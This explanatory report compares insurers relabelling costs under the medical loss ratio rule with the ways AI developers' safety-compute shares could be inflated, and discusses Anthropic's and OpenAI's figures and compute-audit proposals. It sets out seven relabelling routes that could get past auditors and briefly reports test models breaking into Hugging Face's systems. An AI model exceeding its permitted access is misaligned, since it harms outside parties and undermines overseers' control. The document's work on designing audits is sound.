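Suppose an insurer collects $100 million in adjusted premiums from individual customers and has a ratio of 78%, so it owes a $2 million rebate. The table shows three ways it could reach 80% instead, ignoring the three-year average and assuming no customers join or leave.

| $ million | No change | Relabel 2 of costs | Pay 2 more in claims | Cut premiums by 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
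| Adjusted premiums | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97.5 |
| Medical claims | 77 | 77 | 79 | 77 |
| Quality improvement | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Other administrative costs | 14 | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| **Medical loss ratio** | **78%** | **80%** | **80%** | **80%** |
| Rebate | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Profit after rebate** | **6** | **8** | **6** | **5.5** |

Only relabelling raises the insurer's profit. In the factory example, moving a cost left net income unchanged, but here relabelling lets the insurer keep $2 million it would otherwise owe its customers. The insurer gains even if it doesn't reach 80%, because each dollar it relabels up to that point saves it a dollar, whereas China's research tax cut went only to firms that reached the threshold.

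For an insurer below the minimum, paying more in claims costs no more than paying the rebate. Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2018) point out in *Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance* that such an insurer bears the full cost of keeping claims down and gets none of the benefit. It therefore has little reason to fight a hospital's price increase.

### WellPoint's early reclassification

WellPoint, a large commercial insurer, began counting some administrative expenses as medical before the rule took effect. It told investors about the change in March 2010, the month President Obama signed the law. The relabelled expenses were for its nurse hotline, its "clinical health policy" work, and its "health and wellness" work, including disease management and medical management.

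The Senate Commerce Committee's *Implementing Health Insurance Reform* (2010), a report by the committee's majority staff, estimated that WellPoint's change had moved over half a billion dollars from one category to the other. WellPoint's executives expected the change to raise the company's 2010 ratio by 1.7 percentage points, and the company expected more than $30 billion in commercial premiums that year.

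By the older measure, which left out quality improvement, WellPoint's 2009 ratio was 74.9% for individual policies, 81.2% for small employers and 84.9% for large ones. A rise of 1.7 points in each market would have closed a third of the gap for individual policies and taken the large-employer business past its minimum. These averages combine states with very different ratios. For individual policies, the ratio was 62.9% at WellPoint's New Hampshire subsidiary and 95.2% at its Maine subsidiary, and the new law did not allow the high ratio to offset the low one.

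According to Insurance Journal's *Some Health Insurers Shifting Costs Ahead of New Loss Ratio Mandate* (2010), WellPoint's spokeswoman responded that the company would work with regulators to implement the requirement, but her response did not explain why WellPoint had moved the costs.

The company had at least announced the change, and there was no official definition for it to violate. Congress had created the category of "activities that improve health care quality" but left the details to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state regulators, subject to approval by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Someone with no money at stake could reasonably have counted disease management as medical. The timing is more suspicious. WellPoint had traditionally classified these costs as administrative, when investors took a stable or falling ratio as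 a sign of profit, and reclassified them as medical when a high ratio was about to become valuable.

Carl McDonald, an analyst at the investment bank Oppenheimer, expected other insurers to relabel as many expenses as they could. In one of his scenarios, the shift was five percentage points. He thought the industry's profits over the next several years would depend heavily on how much relabelling HHS allowed.

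### How the regulation defines quality improvement

HHS issued its definition in December 2010. It is now section 158.150 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Activities that improve health care quality*.

An insurer must have designed the activity to improve health quality and to make good outcomes more likely in ways that can be objectively measured and verified. The activity must serve individual customers or specified groups of them, although other people may benefit if this adds no cost. It must follow evidence-based medicine, accepted clinical practice or the criteria of a recognised medical, government or accreditation body. Its primary purpose must be to improve health outcomes, prevent hospital readmissions, make patients safer, promote wellness or make better use of health data.

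The regulation then lists 14 exclusions. Many of them cover work that mainly serves the insurer:

- activities designed primarily to control costs
- claims-processing systems
- fraud prevention
- marketing
- setting up contracts and networks with doctors and hospitals
- checking doctors' credentials
- administering incentive payments to customers or employees
- reviewing whether treatment was justified while it is under way or afterwards

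Three more exclusions remove costs that belong elsewhere, namely those of other lines of business, those paid for with grants, and care that a doctor can bill as treatment. Two remove the parts of nurse hotlines and pre-treatment reviews that do not qualify. The last covers anything the regulation does not expressly include, so such a cost counts as administrative unless the insurer persuades HHS that it qualifies.

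Excluding an activity by name saves examiners from arguing about its purpose. They do not have to decide, for example, whether fraud prevention protects patients from unnecessary operations. But the choice of what to exclude can be arbitrary. Fraud reduction does count as quality improvement in Medicare Advantage, the private version of the federal insurance programme for older Americans, according to the *CY 2023 MLR Reporting Instructions* from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). CMS is the HHS agency that runs both sets of rules.

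Under the definition, WellPoint could have counted most wellness and disease management programmes and part of its nurse hotline. Whether its medical management counted would have depended on what the staff did, and the company would have had to show that its clinical policy work qualified. Some of the reclassification therefore matched the rule that followed, so it is hard to call the whole half-billion dollars manipulation.

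### Costs with two purposes

Insurers often use the same staff and computers for both quality improvement and ordinary business. The table combines the regulation with the explanations that HHS (2022) gave when it amended the definition.

| Cost | Amount that counts as quality improvement |
|---|---|
| A nurse who spends 40% of her time on discharge planning | 40% of her salary and benefits |
| Her office, computer and general software licence | None |
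| Software designed and used mainly to report quality measures | Its cost |
| A computer system that mainly processes claims but also supports quality work | None |
| A nurse hotline that also does other work | The portion that meets the definition |
| A programme designed mainly to save money that also improves health | None |
| A contractor that runs a wellness programme | Its direct costs, without overhead or profit |

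The rule divides staff costs because an insurer can record how people spend their time, and HHS expects it to keep those records. The whole cost of a shared computer system is classified by the system's main use. This is simpler to check than a percentage, but when the uses are almost evenly split, the classification of the whole cost depends on a close judgement. An insurer that used a system about equally for claims and quality work would have an incentive to argue that quality work was the main use.

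### What the examiners found

CMS has examined insurers' reports since 2015. Its *MLR Examinations* describes internal reviews that look for omissions and questionable figures, and external audits that check each part of a report against the insurer's documents. The *HMO Louisiana 2014 Final MLR Examination Report* ordered corrections to quality improvement reporting but found no effect on rebates. The *Network Health Plan Final MLR Examination Report* found numerous errors in a 2017 filing that affected rebates, and the *Tufts Associated HMO Final MLR Examination Report* found some in a 2019 filing that also affected them. According to Davenport, the examinations show that insurers often lacked the records to support the quality spending they reported.

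When HHS (2022) proposed the amendment in January 2022, it said that some insurers counted only the pay of staff who did quality work as quality spending, while others added a share of rent, utilities, executive salaries, lobbying, company parties and wall art. Some assigned a fixed percentage of their entire IT costs to quality, although the computers mostly handled billing and claims. Where HHS could measure these indirect costs, they often inflated quality spending by 33% to 50%. In many other cases, it found no reasonable way to connect them to quality.

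Inflating quality spending raises the ratio only modestly, because that spending is about 1% of premiums. If the invented insurer inflated its $1 million of quality spending by half, its ratio would rise from 78% to 78.5% and it would save $500,000.

HHS found a much larger distortion in medical claims, the category that should be easiest to verify. Insurers may count bonuses to doctors and hospitals as claims, and most such bonuses reward good care. But some contracts required a payment whenever the insurer's own ratio fell too low. Suppose the invented insurer has a year with unusually low claims of $60 million and quality spending of $1 million. It should owe a rebate of $19 million. If it instead pays that $19 million to a hospital group as an "incentive" under such a contract, its ratio rises to 80% and it owes no rebate. Reported claims are then 32% too high, which is in line with the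 30% to 40% that HHS found in some cases. If the same parent company owns the insurer and the hospital group, the money stays within the parent's group of companies. Some of the payments went directly to a parent company that treated no patients.

The 2022 amendments therefore also require bonuses to depend on clearly defined, measurable and documented standards of care that apply to the doctors or hospitals being paid. HHS acknowledged that abuses would still be hard to spot, because insurers report only their total bonus payments for each state and market and do not have to describe the schemes.

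### Why only directly related costs count

The amendment limited the quality improvement category to spending "directly related" to qualifying activities. HHS argued that most overhead would exist even if the insurer did no quality work. The same reasoning would have ruled out DXC's data centre costs. HHS also said that many insurers had no accurate way to divide overhead and often did so arbitrarily. Insurers that counted only direct costs were at a disadvantage, because their competitors' ratios looked better without justification.

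Several commenters on the proposal wanted insurers to count a proportionate share of overhead, since staff who do quality work need desks and computers. HHS agreed to include employee benefits but rejected the rest, saying that having some employees work on quality barely changes what an insurer spends on buildings and equipment. That argument is convincing when a few nurses work in an existing office, but less so when an insurer leases a new floor for a large care team, because the rule will then understate the team's real cost. HHS accepted some inaccuracy in return for a boundary it could enforce.

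Other commenters objected to excluding contractors' overhead and profits because they thought it would discourage insurers from hiring experts. HHS replied that an insurer could not count its own overhead or profit if it did the work itself, so a contractor should face the same limit. Without that limit, an insurer could count overhead as quality spending by outsourcing the work.

From the 2017 reporting year, HHS let insurers claim a flat 0.8% of premiums as quality spending instead of itemising it. An insurer that chose this option could not gain by relabelling other costs as quality improvement, but it received the same credit even if it did no quality work. A federal court struck down the option in March 2021, and insurers had to itemise again from the 2020 reporting year.

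The limit to direct costs took effect with reports for 2021, although HHS said it would not penalise insurers for that year if they made a good-faith effort to comply. Myers and Stauffer's *Prohibited Costs in QIA* explains that CMS has since applied the ban on indirect costs to private plans in Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. The definition for commercial insurers had not changed again by August 2026.

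### Whether insurers changed their spending or their labels

Insurers paid more than $1 billion in rebates for 2011 and less in the years that followed. Rebates would fall whether insurers cut premiums, paid more in claims or relabelled costs, so the decline alone doesn't show how they responded. Cicala and his co-authors tried to separate these responses using insurers' regulatory filings from 2005 to 2013. They compared insurers whose average ratio before the law was below the new minimum with insurers that already complied or were exempt, and looked at how the difference between the groups changed after 2010.

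In the individual market, the affected insurers' ratios rose by 7.3 percentage points more than expected, close to the average shortfall of about 8 points. Their claims per customer rose by about 7% on average over the three years, and by about 11% in 2013. Premiums showed no clear change. Insurers that started further below the minimum may have cut premiums at first, but this effect faded. For employer policies, claims rose by about 2%, though this estimate is imprecise, and premiums did not change.

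Relabelled administrative costs are too small to explain these results. Reported quality spending rose by about 12% at affected insurers, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero. That increase would add only about 0.1 percentage points to the ratio if quality spending were 1% of premiums. Administrative costs appeared to fall by around 13%, and Cicala and colleagues interpret this as a sign that insurers put less effort into controlling claims. Both estimates are only suggestive, because the data for them begin in 2010 and earlier trends can't be checked.

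The researchers also compared insurers' raw claims with the adjusted figures used for the rule. The adjustments added only 2 percentage points more at insurers that would otherwise owe a rebate, which the researchers take as evidence of limited room for relabelling. That difference is small beside the overall rise, but it would be enough to cancel the invented insurer's entire rebate. Higher claims could also include bonuses like those HHS later found, so the study is stronger evidence against relabelled overhead than against padded claims.

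Other parts of the Affordable Care Act took effect at about the same time, including a requirement to let people stay on their parents' insurance until they turned 26. New customers could explain the higher claims only if they were much sicker than existing ones. Even if enrolment at affected insurers had grown by 20%, the top of the plausible range, the newcomers would have had to cost 42% more than everyone else. The researchers think it more likely that insurers offered more generous coverage or bargained less hard with hospitals. More generous coverage would benefit patients, but weaker bargaining might only raise prices, and the researchers could not tell from the data which had happened.

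Some insurers also raised their ratios by overestimating the cost of treatment they had not yet paid for, which insurers have to estimate at the end of each year. Eastman, Eckles and Van Buskirk (2018), in *Accounting-Based Regulation*, found that insurers consistently set these estimates too high when an accurate figure would have triggered a rebate. They estimated that about 14% of insurers did this strategically and that customers lost hundreds of millions of dollars in rebates. This is accrual management rather than classification shifting. According to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Insurers Are Overestimating Costs, Lowering Rebates Owed to Policyholders*, Eckles suggested that regulators could count only costs that insurers had already paid, or recover rebates later when estimates proved too high.

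A minimum can also lead companies that exceed it to reduce the share they spend on care. Callaghan, Plummer and Wempe (2020), in *Health Insurers’ Claims and Premiums Under the Affordable Care Act*, found that insurance plans on both sides of the minimum managed their ratios towards it, with plans above it letting theirs fall.

### How far the comparison with AI safety goes

An AI developer's safety spending would raise many of the same questions as an insurer's quality spending. Researchers may divide their time between safety and product work, and both kinds of work may use the same chips. The developer could count part of the cost of its offices, executives and data centres as safety spending, even though it would need them anyway. Proposed limits on capability compute would also require someone to divide shared resources. Time records and a ban on counting overhead could help in measuring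 the share spent on safety, as they do for insurers.

The main difference is that outsiders can verify much more of an insurer's spending on care than of an AI developer's spending on safety. In the invented insurer's ratio of 78%, 77 points come from medical claims. Each claim should involve a patient and a doctor or hospital that keeps its own records, so an examiner can check whether the treatment took place. Research leaves far less evidence outside the company. A cloud provider's invoice might confirm how many GPU-hours a developer used, but not whether they went to studying deception in models or improving a coding product. A safety share would therefore consist almost entirely of costs like those in the insurer's remaining point, which are classified by their purpose.

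Outside records also have limits, because they can confirm a payment without showing that it was labelled correctly. Under the bonus contracts, the hospital groups did receive the money, and their accounts would have confirmed it. An AI developer could likewise pay an affiliated company for "safety services" and produce a genuine invoice.

Insurers can also cite accepted clinical practice and recognised medical bodies when they claim that an activity improves care. AI safety is a younger field, and its researchers disagree more about which work reduces risk. A regulator that copied the insurers' definition would have to decide whose judgement to use in place of those medical standards.

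Even accurate labels would not guarantee that the money is spent usefully. An insurer below its minimum share for care loses nothing by paying a hospital more for the same treatment. Similarly, a developer below a minimum safety share could run a safety test on far more chips than the test needed. That spending would be correctly classified but would add little to safety.

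## How an AI developer's safety figure could be inflated

In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an estimate that safety accounts for 6% of its research compute. Such figures are rare. The estimate appeared in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also reports how much of the company's research is done by AI and how closely the company oversees its AI agents, programs that act with little human direction.

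Anthropic published these measurements days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to coordinate a slowdown. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company described compute as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. However, the number of chips a company ran is easier to verify than what it used them for.

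The estimate covers 13 to 20 July 2026. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic left out work that advances both safety and capability, as well as the compute that runs its safety classifiers, which are models that screen for dangerous content. It therefore called the 6% conservative. Safety's share of AI-driven research alone was about 12%.

Anthropic also warned that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't measure the company's whole safety effort. Ten researchers might spend a month studying how a small model works and use less compute than one day of a large training run. Their work would make up a much larger part of a safety figure based on spending, which would include their salaries. Anthropic calls its measurements prototypes and says comparing developers would require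 a common method and independent verification.

### Two OpenAI figures of 20%

OpenAI introduced a new monitoring system for its riskiest work in August 2026, after models it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a code-hosting company. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, explains that the system adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers. If it covered a tenth of a developer's compute, monitoring would add only 2% to the total. Even if it covered everything, monitoring would make up a sixth of the new total (20 units out of 120). The 20% also pays for running a safeguard, whereas Anthropic's 6% pays for research.

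An older OpenAI figure refers to compute promised, not compute used. In July 2023 the company pledged to give its superalignment team, over four years, 20% of the compute it had secured by then. The team worked on controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024 after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune later reported, citing anonymous sources, that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests.

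Because the pledge referred to compute secured by a fixed date, it would have shrunk as a share of the company's computing as the company grew, even if OpenAI had kept it. Suppose a developer has secured 100 units of compute when it pledges 20% of them to a team over four years. It must give the team 20 units, or 5 a year if spread evenly. If the developer is using 500 units a year by the fourth year, the team's 5 units are 1% of that year's total.

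| Figure | What it counts | What it is a percentage of |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 6% | Safety research, without dual-purpose work | AI research and development compute, 13–20 July 2026 |
| Anthropic, 12% | Safety research driven by AI | AI-driven research and development compute, same dates |
| OpenAI in 2026, 20% | Extra compute for monitoring | Compute cost of the monitored work |
| OpenAI in 2023, 20% | Compute promised to one team over four years | Compute secured by July 2023 |

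The figures don't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic devotes more to safety, even though OpenAI's percentage is three times Anthropic's.

### What share-offering documents add

A company that sells shares to the public must publish audited accounts, which would be a better place for a safety figure than a blog post. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, held its offering in June 2026 and that OpenAI's should follow in 2027. Anthropic filed its offering document on 26 October. American accounting rules require such companies to report their total research and development expense, but not how much of it went to safety.

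The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, a legal structure the company calls consistent with its commitment to safety. Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. That duty doesn't require it to spend any particular amount on safety.

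Two days later, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz listed ten main points from the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). They include about $800 billion of compute commitments and $131 billion in hand, but no amount for safety. This is only weak evidence that the filing contains no such amount, since he skipped much of the technical material. Anyone looking for one would have to search the notes to the accounts as well as the description of the business.

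### Seven ways to raise the figure

A hypothetical developer uses 100 units of compute in a typical week: 64 for capability work, 4 for safety research and 32 for serving customers. Safety research takes 5.9% of its research compute (4 of 68 units), close to Anthropic's estimate. Capability work takes 64% of its total compute, about the same as the 66% in Dean and Larsen's example of a developer that is not slowing down. The developer wants to report a higher safety share without giving its safety researchers more compute.

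The developer could start by relabelling a project. Suppose 3.2 of its 64 units of capability compute go to training a code-checking model, mainly to improve a coding product. A manager reclassifies the project as safety because the model could also check other AI systems' code, and safety compute rises from 4 to 7.2 units.

Counting dual-purpose work in full has a similar effect. One training run of 3 units might teach a model both to follow instructions more reliably and to refuse dangerous requests. Under Anthropic's method, none of it would count as safety, and under an even split, 1.5 units would. If the developer counts all 3, it reports 7 units of safety compute. It might argue that safety alone would have required the run, but the product team could say the same about its own needs.

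If the developer sorts compute by department, it can raise the figure by moving a team. It might transfer the engineers who build its general testing tools, along with the 2 units they use, from the product division to the safety division, while they keep building the same tools for the same colleagues. A reorganisation can also lower such a figure. When OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team, it said it would integrate the work into its wider research. A count by department would have fallen even if every researcher had continued the same project.

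A developer could also inflate its safety figure by choosing how to divide compute that belongs to no single project, such as failed jobs, idle chips and equipment tests. Suppose this overhead accounts for 10 of the 64 units that the developer records as capability work. Safety uses 4 of the other 58 research units, so dividing the overhead by use would assign about 0.7 units to safety. But if safety researchers make up a fifth of the research staff, dividing it by headcount would assign 2 units to safety. That would inflate the safety figure by half, about as much as the overhead in the worst cases that the US health department described among insurers.

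The developer could instead leave its safety compute at 4 units and narrow the denominator. Those 4 units are 4% of all its compute and 5.9% of its research compute. If the developer reclassifies its largest training run, which uses 40 units, from research to "production", the safety share of research compute rises to 14.3%. The new label would remove from the denominator most of the work that people want to compare with safety research, though it could be reasonable for other purposes, such as planning when chips will be free.

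The choice of week matters too, because large training runs stop and start. If capability work falls from 64 units to 36 while engineers repair a cluster, safety's share of research compute rises to 10% for that week. The share would be 6.6% over a four-week period that included three normal weeks. A pause for safety reasons could have the same effect. Constantin reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models for two weeks in 2026 and kept its largest planned run on hold. Safety's share of compute in those two weeks might have been unusually high, depending on what OpenAI did with the spare chips.

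Finally, the developer could change its definition between reports. Suppose its safety classifiers use 2 of the 32 units that serve customers. It excludes those 2 units from safety compute in its first report, as Anthropic did, and includes them in its second. Its reported safety compute grows by 50%, from 4 units to 6, although the classifiers were running during both periods. Either definition would be acceptable if the developer used it in both reports, but IFRS 18 would not oblige it to restate the first figure.

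| Change | Safety compute | Research compute used as the total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 68 | 5.9% |
| Relabel the code-checking project | 7.2 | 68 | 10.6% |
| Count the dual-purpose run in full | 7 | 68 | 10.3% |
| Move the testing-tools team | 6 | 68 | 8.8% |
| Divide overhead by headcount | 6 | 68 | 8.8% |
| Leave out the largest training run | 4 | 28 | 14.3% |
| Report the week of the repairs | 4 | 40 | 10.0% |
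| Start counting safety classifiers | 6 | 70 | 8.6% |

In the last row, the classifiers' 2 units are also added to the total. If a developer combined several of these changes, counting the relabelled project, the dual-purpose run, the testing-tools team and the overhead as safety, it would report 14.2 units of safety compute, or 20.9% of its research compute.

### Why a small amount of relabelling matters

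The safety figure is easy to inflate because capability work is so much larger. Let C be the compute for capability work and S the compute for safety. If the developer relabels a fraction f of its capability work, it adds fC to the safety figure, which becomes S + fC. The increase as a proportion of the original figure is:

(S + fC − S) ÷ S = fC ÷ S

The invented developer uses 64 units of compute for capability work (C) and 4 for safety work (S). Relabelling 5% of the capability work as safety moves 3.2 units and inflates the safety figure by 0.05 × 64 ÷ 4 = 0.8, or 80%. The capability figure falls by only 5%, from 64 units to 60.8. To double its reported safety compute, the developer would need to relabel 6.25% of its capability work.

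The effect weakens as the real safety share grows. At a developer that divided its research compute equally between safety and capability work, relabelling 5% of capability work would inflate the safety figure by only 5%. The developers that do the least safety research therefore need to relabel the least work to raise their figures by a given percentage.

Honest mistakes have a similar effect. Suppose the invented developer's staff accidentally put 5% of each category into the other. They count 3.2 units of capability work as safety and 0.2 units of safety work as capability, so the reported safety figure is 4 − 0.2 + 3.2 = 7. An auditor who found equal error rates in both directions could correctly conclude that the staff were unbiased, even though the published figure was 75% too high.

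This also makes an ordinary materiality threshold unsuitable. The relabelled project uses 3.2% of the developer's total compute, so an auditor who ignored errors below 5% of the total would let it pass. To keep the safety figure within 10% of its true value, the auditor would have to limit the net error to 0.4 units, or about 0.6% of capability work.

A limit on capability compute would be less sensitive to the same mistakes, because it would apply to the larger category. Westover and Sheffield would also rather count harmless work as capability than miss real capability work. This preference would tend to make a safety figure too low, which is a reason not to judge a developer's safety effort by the work that such a definition doesn't count as capability.

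### Reasons to inflate it and reasons not to

Besides earning public credit, a high safety share could help a developer recruit researchers who worry about AI risk and argue against stricter regulation. A high share could become more valuable if governments or companies agreed to reserve compute for safety work, a possibility that Anthropic discussed in its September analysis, according to EconoTimes. A team short of chips could then apply for the reserved ones by describing its project as safety research, even if the company's leaders had no wish to relabel work. DXC's business units had a similar incentive.

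Shareholders may not want a high safety figure if they see safety research as money that could have gone into a better product. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic, in its filing, plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety and tries to sound like a normal business. If he is right, a developer might prefer to use a broad definition of safety spending with legislators and a narrow one with investors. Publishing one definition for both audiences would make that harder.

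Anthropic's definition tends to produce a low figure because it doesn't count dual-purpose work. This is some evidence that Anthropic wasn't trying to make the 6% look impressive. But a strict first definition would also leave room to broaden it later, so the next report will be more informative if it uses the same definition.

Employees are an obvious check on inflated figures. The researchers who train the code-checking model know what it is for, and safety researchers would notice if their department's reported compute rose by 80% while they still had to wait for chips. The reports about OpenAI's 2023 pledge relied on people with inside knowledge. But an employee may see only one project and not know how the company adds up the total. At DXC, the assistant controller noticed the problem and complained repeatedly, but still certified the accounts.

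Employees may also know less about individual computing jobs as AI takes over more of the research. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家. If an AI agent starts a job and writes its description, there may be no employee who can say from memory why the job ran.

Legal liability is another reason for developers to report safety spending carefully. The SEC's case against DXC concerned a figure the company reported voluntarily, and the SEC did not need to prove that anyone had lied. A developer would face a stricter test if it stated safety's share of its spending in a stock-offering document, because the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue a company over a material misstatement in such a document even if the company did not intend to mislead them.

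But investors would first have to show that the figure was wrong and mattered to them, which would be hard if the developer had never defined "safety". To reduce the risk of a lawsuit, a careful developer may therefore define its terms, while another may keep them vague or publish no figure.

Outside evaluators could examine the records directly. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, so that they can monitor measures such as its compute allocation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, provides an early example of such access. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) covers how far AI is speeding up the company's research, not safety spending. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR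 had found most informative, saying it did so to keep confidential information from helping other developers.

Evaluators of a safety share would probably face the same difficulty, because a description detailed enough to show what a training run was for might also help a competitor. They could still report whether they agreed with the developer's classification and how much evidence the developer had withheld. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Readers would then be relying on the evaluators' judgement, which is better than relying on the developer's alone, but they could not test a different definition themselves.

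### What is documented at AI developers

No public evidence shows that an AI developer has deliberately inflated a safety figure by any of these routes, but Anthropic has made some of the choices they involve. It reported its safety share as a percentage of research compute rather than all compute, and for a single week. It disclosed both choices, and nothing suggests that it chose the week to get a higher figure. Figures for the surrounding weeks would show whether that week was typical.

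OpenAI reorganised a safety team, but not to improve a published safety share. Reports about its 2023 pledge describe a team that didn't receive the promised compute. Counting ordinary product work towards the pledged 20% would have been classification shifting, but the reports don't allege that OpenAI did this.

The other routes are possible, but there is no documented case of a developer raising its reported safety share by relabelling a capability project as safety, counting dual-purpose work in full, or loading overhead onto its safety figure. No developer is known to have changed its definition between two published safety shares either. This is only mildly reassuring, because DXC's misclassification came to light through internal emails and spreadsheets, and regulators have not examined an AI developer's compute records in the same way.

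### Counting safety publications

One way to avoid relying on a developer's labels is to classify the research it publishes. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a blog post from January 2026, tried this with 59 OpenAI blog posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025, and 233 Google DeepMind papers from 2023 onwards.

The author used a Google AI model to estimate from each title the probability that the work concerned safety, capabilities or something else. The author rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve to each company's results over time. Anthropic's share of safety publications had fallen markedly, OpenAI's had risen, and DeepMind's seemed to have improved slightly from a low level. The author concluded that someone judging OpenAI and Anthropic only by their current output might rank them equally, despite Anthropic's stronger reputation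 for safety.

A developer can't change the result of this method by moving a cost in its private records, and anyone can repeat the count with different rules. But titles are weak evidence of what a project was for. A paper called "Improving reliability in coding agents" could describe work meant to prevent dangerous actions or to sell more subscriptions. Rounding also discards dual-purpose work, because a title with a 45% chance of being about safety counts as zero, even if the model gave safety a higher probability than either alternative.

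The author's main reservation is that the count gives a short post about a small experiment the same weight as the result of a year's work. The companies also publish differently. DeepMind's index lists research papers, while the other two collections consist of blog posts, and OpenAI seems more selective about its posts than Anthropic. The author thinks DeepMind's share is probably closer to how its researchers spend their time.

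The decline in Anthropic's safety share might also reflect more publicity for its other work. If a company publishes ten safety posts every year while its product-related posts rise from ten to 30, its safety share falls from 50% to 25% with no cut in safety research. The author acknowledges this possibility, which the count can't rule out.

The count also cannot confirm or contradict Anthropic's 6%. It ends in 2025, while the compute estimate is for one week in July 2026, and safety research that needs few chips can still produce many papers. Some safety work may also never be published, particularly if publishing it would help people misuse a model. A sudden divergence between a developer's publications and its reported safety compute would be a reason to ask questions. But if developers began to be rewarded for the count, they could raise it by splitting one safety project into three posts.

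## Proposals to define and audit capability compute

Proposals made in 2026 to slow AI development would give developers a stronger reason to relabel work than reputation does. If a law let a developer use only 15% of its compute for capability work, whether a training run could go ahead might depend on whether it counted as capability work.

In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "pacing" AI, or controlling how soon it reaches a given level of ability. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) set out four options about a week later. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive,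 Mark Zuckerberg, had suggested moving some of the company's compute from research to serving customers.

Almost all such plans need someone to establish what a developer's chips are doing. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that this applies even to rules that don't mention compute. For example, if a developer needs approval before each large training run, an auditor has to check that the developer isn't doing an unapproved run on chips it says are being used for something else.

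### From job logs to a public report

Dean and Larsen described in November how these disclosures could work. Their proposal, like Lifland's, appeared on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

The developer would keep a database of every job on its chips, recording the GPU-hours, chip type and time. For research jobs, it would also record the owner, the code and the datasets. For jobs that run a model, it would record which model ran, how much text it processed and whether the output feeds into training. The database would also include transcripts, unless the developer had promised a customer not to keep them.

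Entries would also link to one another. If an AI agent starts a training run, the run's entry would identify the agent, which would help with jobs that no employee remembers starting. But the fields Dean and Larsen list don't include the reason for a job. An auditor could tell from the code and data that a job trained a model to find bugs, but not whether the developer wanted the model for oversight or for a product.

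The developer would then convert the hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. It would publish its conversion ratios, which can change the result. If capability work runs mostly on newer chips, understating their performance would lower the reported capability share. AI models and human reviewers would sort the jobs into capability and non-capability work. The developer would also estimate how much compute sat idle because of downtime, spare chips or racks not yet in use.

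Dean and Larsen give an example of the resulting report, and another for the same developer after a slowdown.

| Share of all compute | No slowdown | After a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, with output that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| **Total capability compute** | **66%** | **20%** |
| Serving customers, other | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
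| Non-capability research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The developer might publish such a report every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the figures first in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires from large AI developers, then moving them as soon as possible to disclosures that carry real legal liability, such as financial disclosures.

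The report would also describe perhaps 30 non-capability projects, chosen at random, with larger projects more likely to be picked. Suppose a tenth of the compute labelled non-capability is really capability work. If each draw is independent, the chance that the sample includes at least one mislabelled project is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If only a hundredth is mislabelled, the chance falls to 26%. The method is good at catching large errors if readers can recognise them. The invented developer's code-checking project would make up 44% of its reported safety compute after relabelling, so it would almost certainly appear in the sample. But readers could not tell from a description such as "trains a model to find errors in AI-written code" that the project's main purpose was to improve a coding product.

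Finally, an outside auditor would verify the report. Lifland divides this into checking that the compute the auditor can see is allocated as claimed and that there is no other compute. Ordinary audit procedures can help with both, but the auditor also needs to know which work counts as capability work.

### Why work with two effects counts as capability work

Dean and Larsen count compute as capability compute if it improves capability at all, even if it also improves safety. This includes running experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating and filtering training data, training more capable models, and using models internally in any way that supports this work.

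Counting mixed work as capability work suits the purpose of a limit, because a training run that makes a model more capable brings the next level of capability closer, whatever else the run achieves. If mixed work counted as safety, a developer could keep much of its research going by identifying a safety benefit in each project. The rule also means that auditors do not have to judge what managers intended, as does a rule that assigns every mixed cost to ordinary expenses.

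The proposal is less clear about how large the effect must be. It gives the "any positive effect" test but also describes non-capability research as work with "minimal" effects on capability. It also says the exact definition matters little as long as developers can't use exempt compute in ways that have large effects. A project that slightly improves a model's reasoning would count as capability work under the "any" test but might be exempt under the "minimal" one. The "any" test could exempt very little, because much safety research teaches developers something about how to build better models. An auditor would need a single threshold, preferably with examples on either side of it.

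### What an error of 6% would mean

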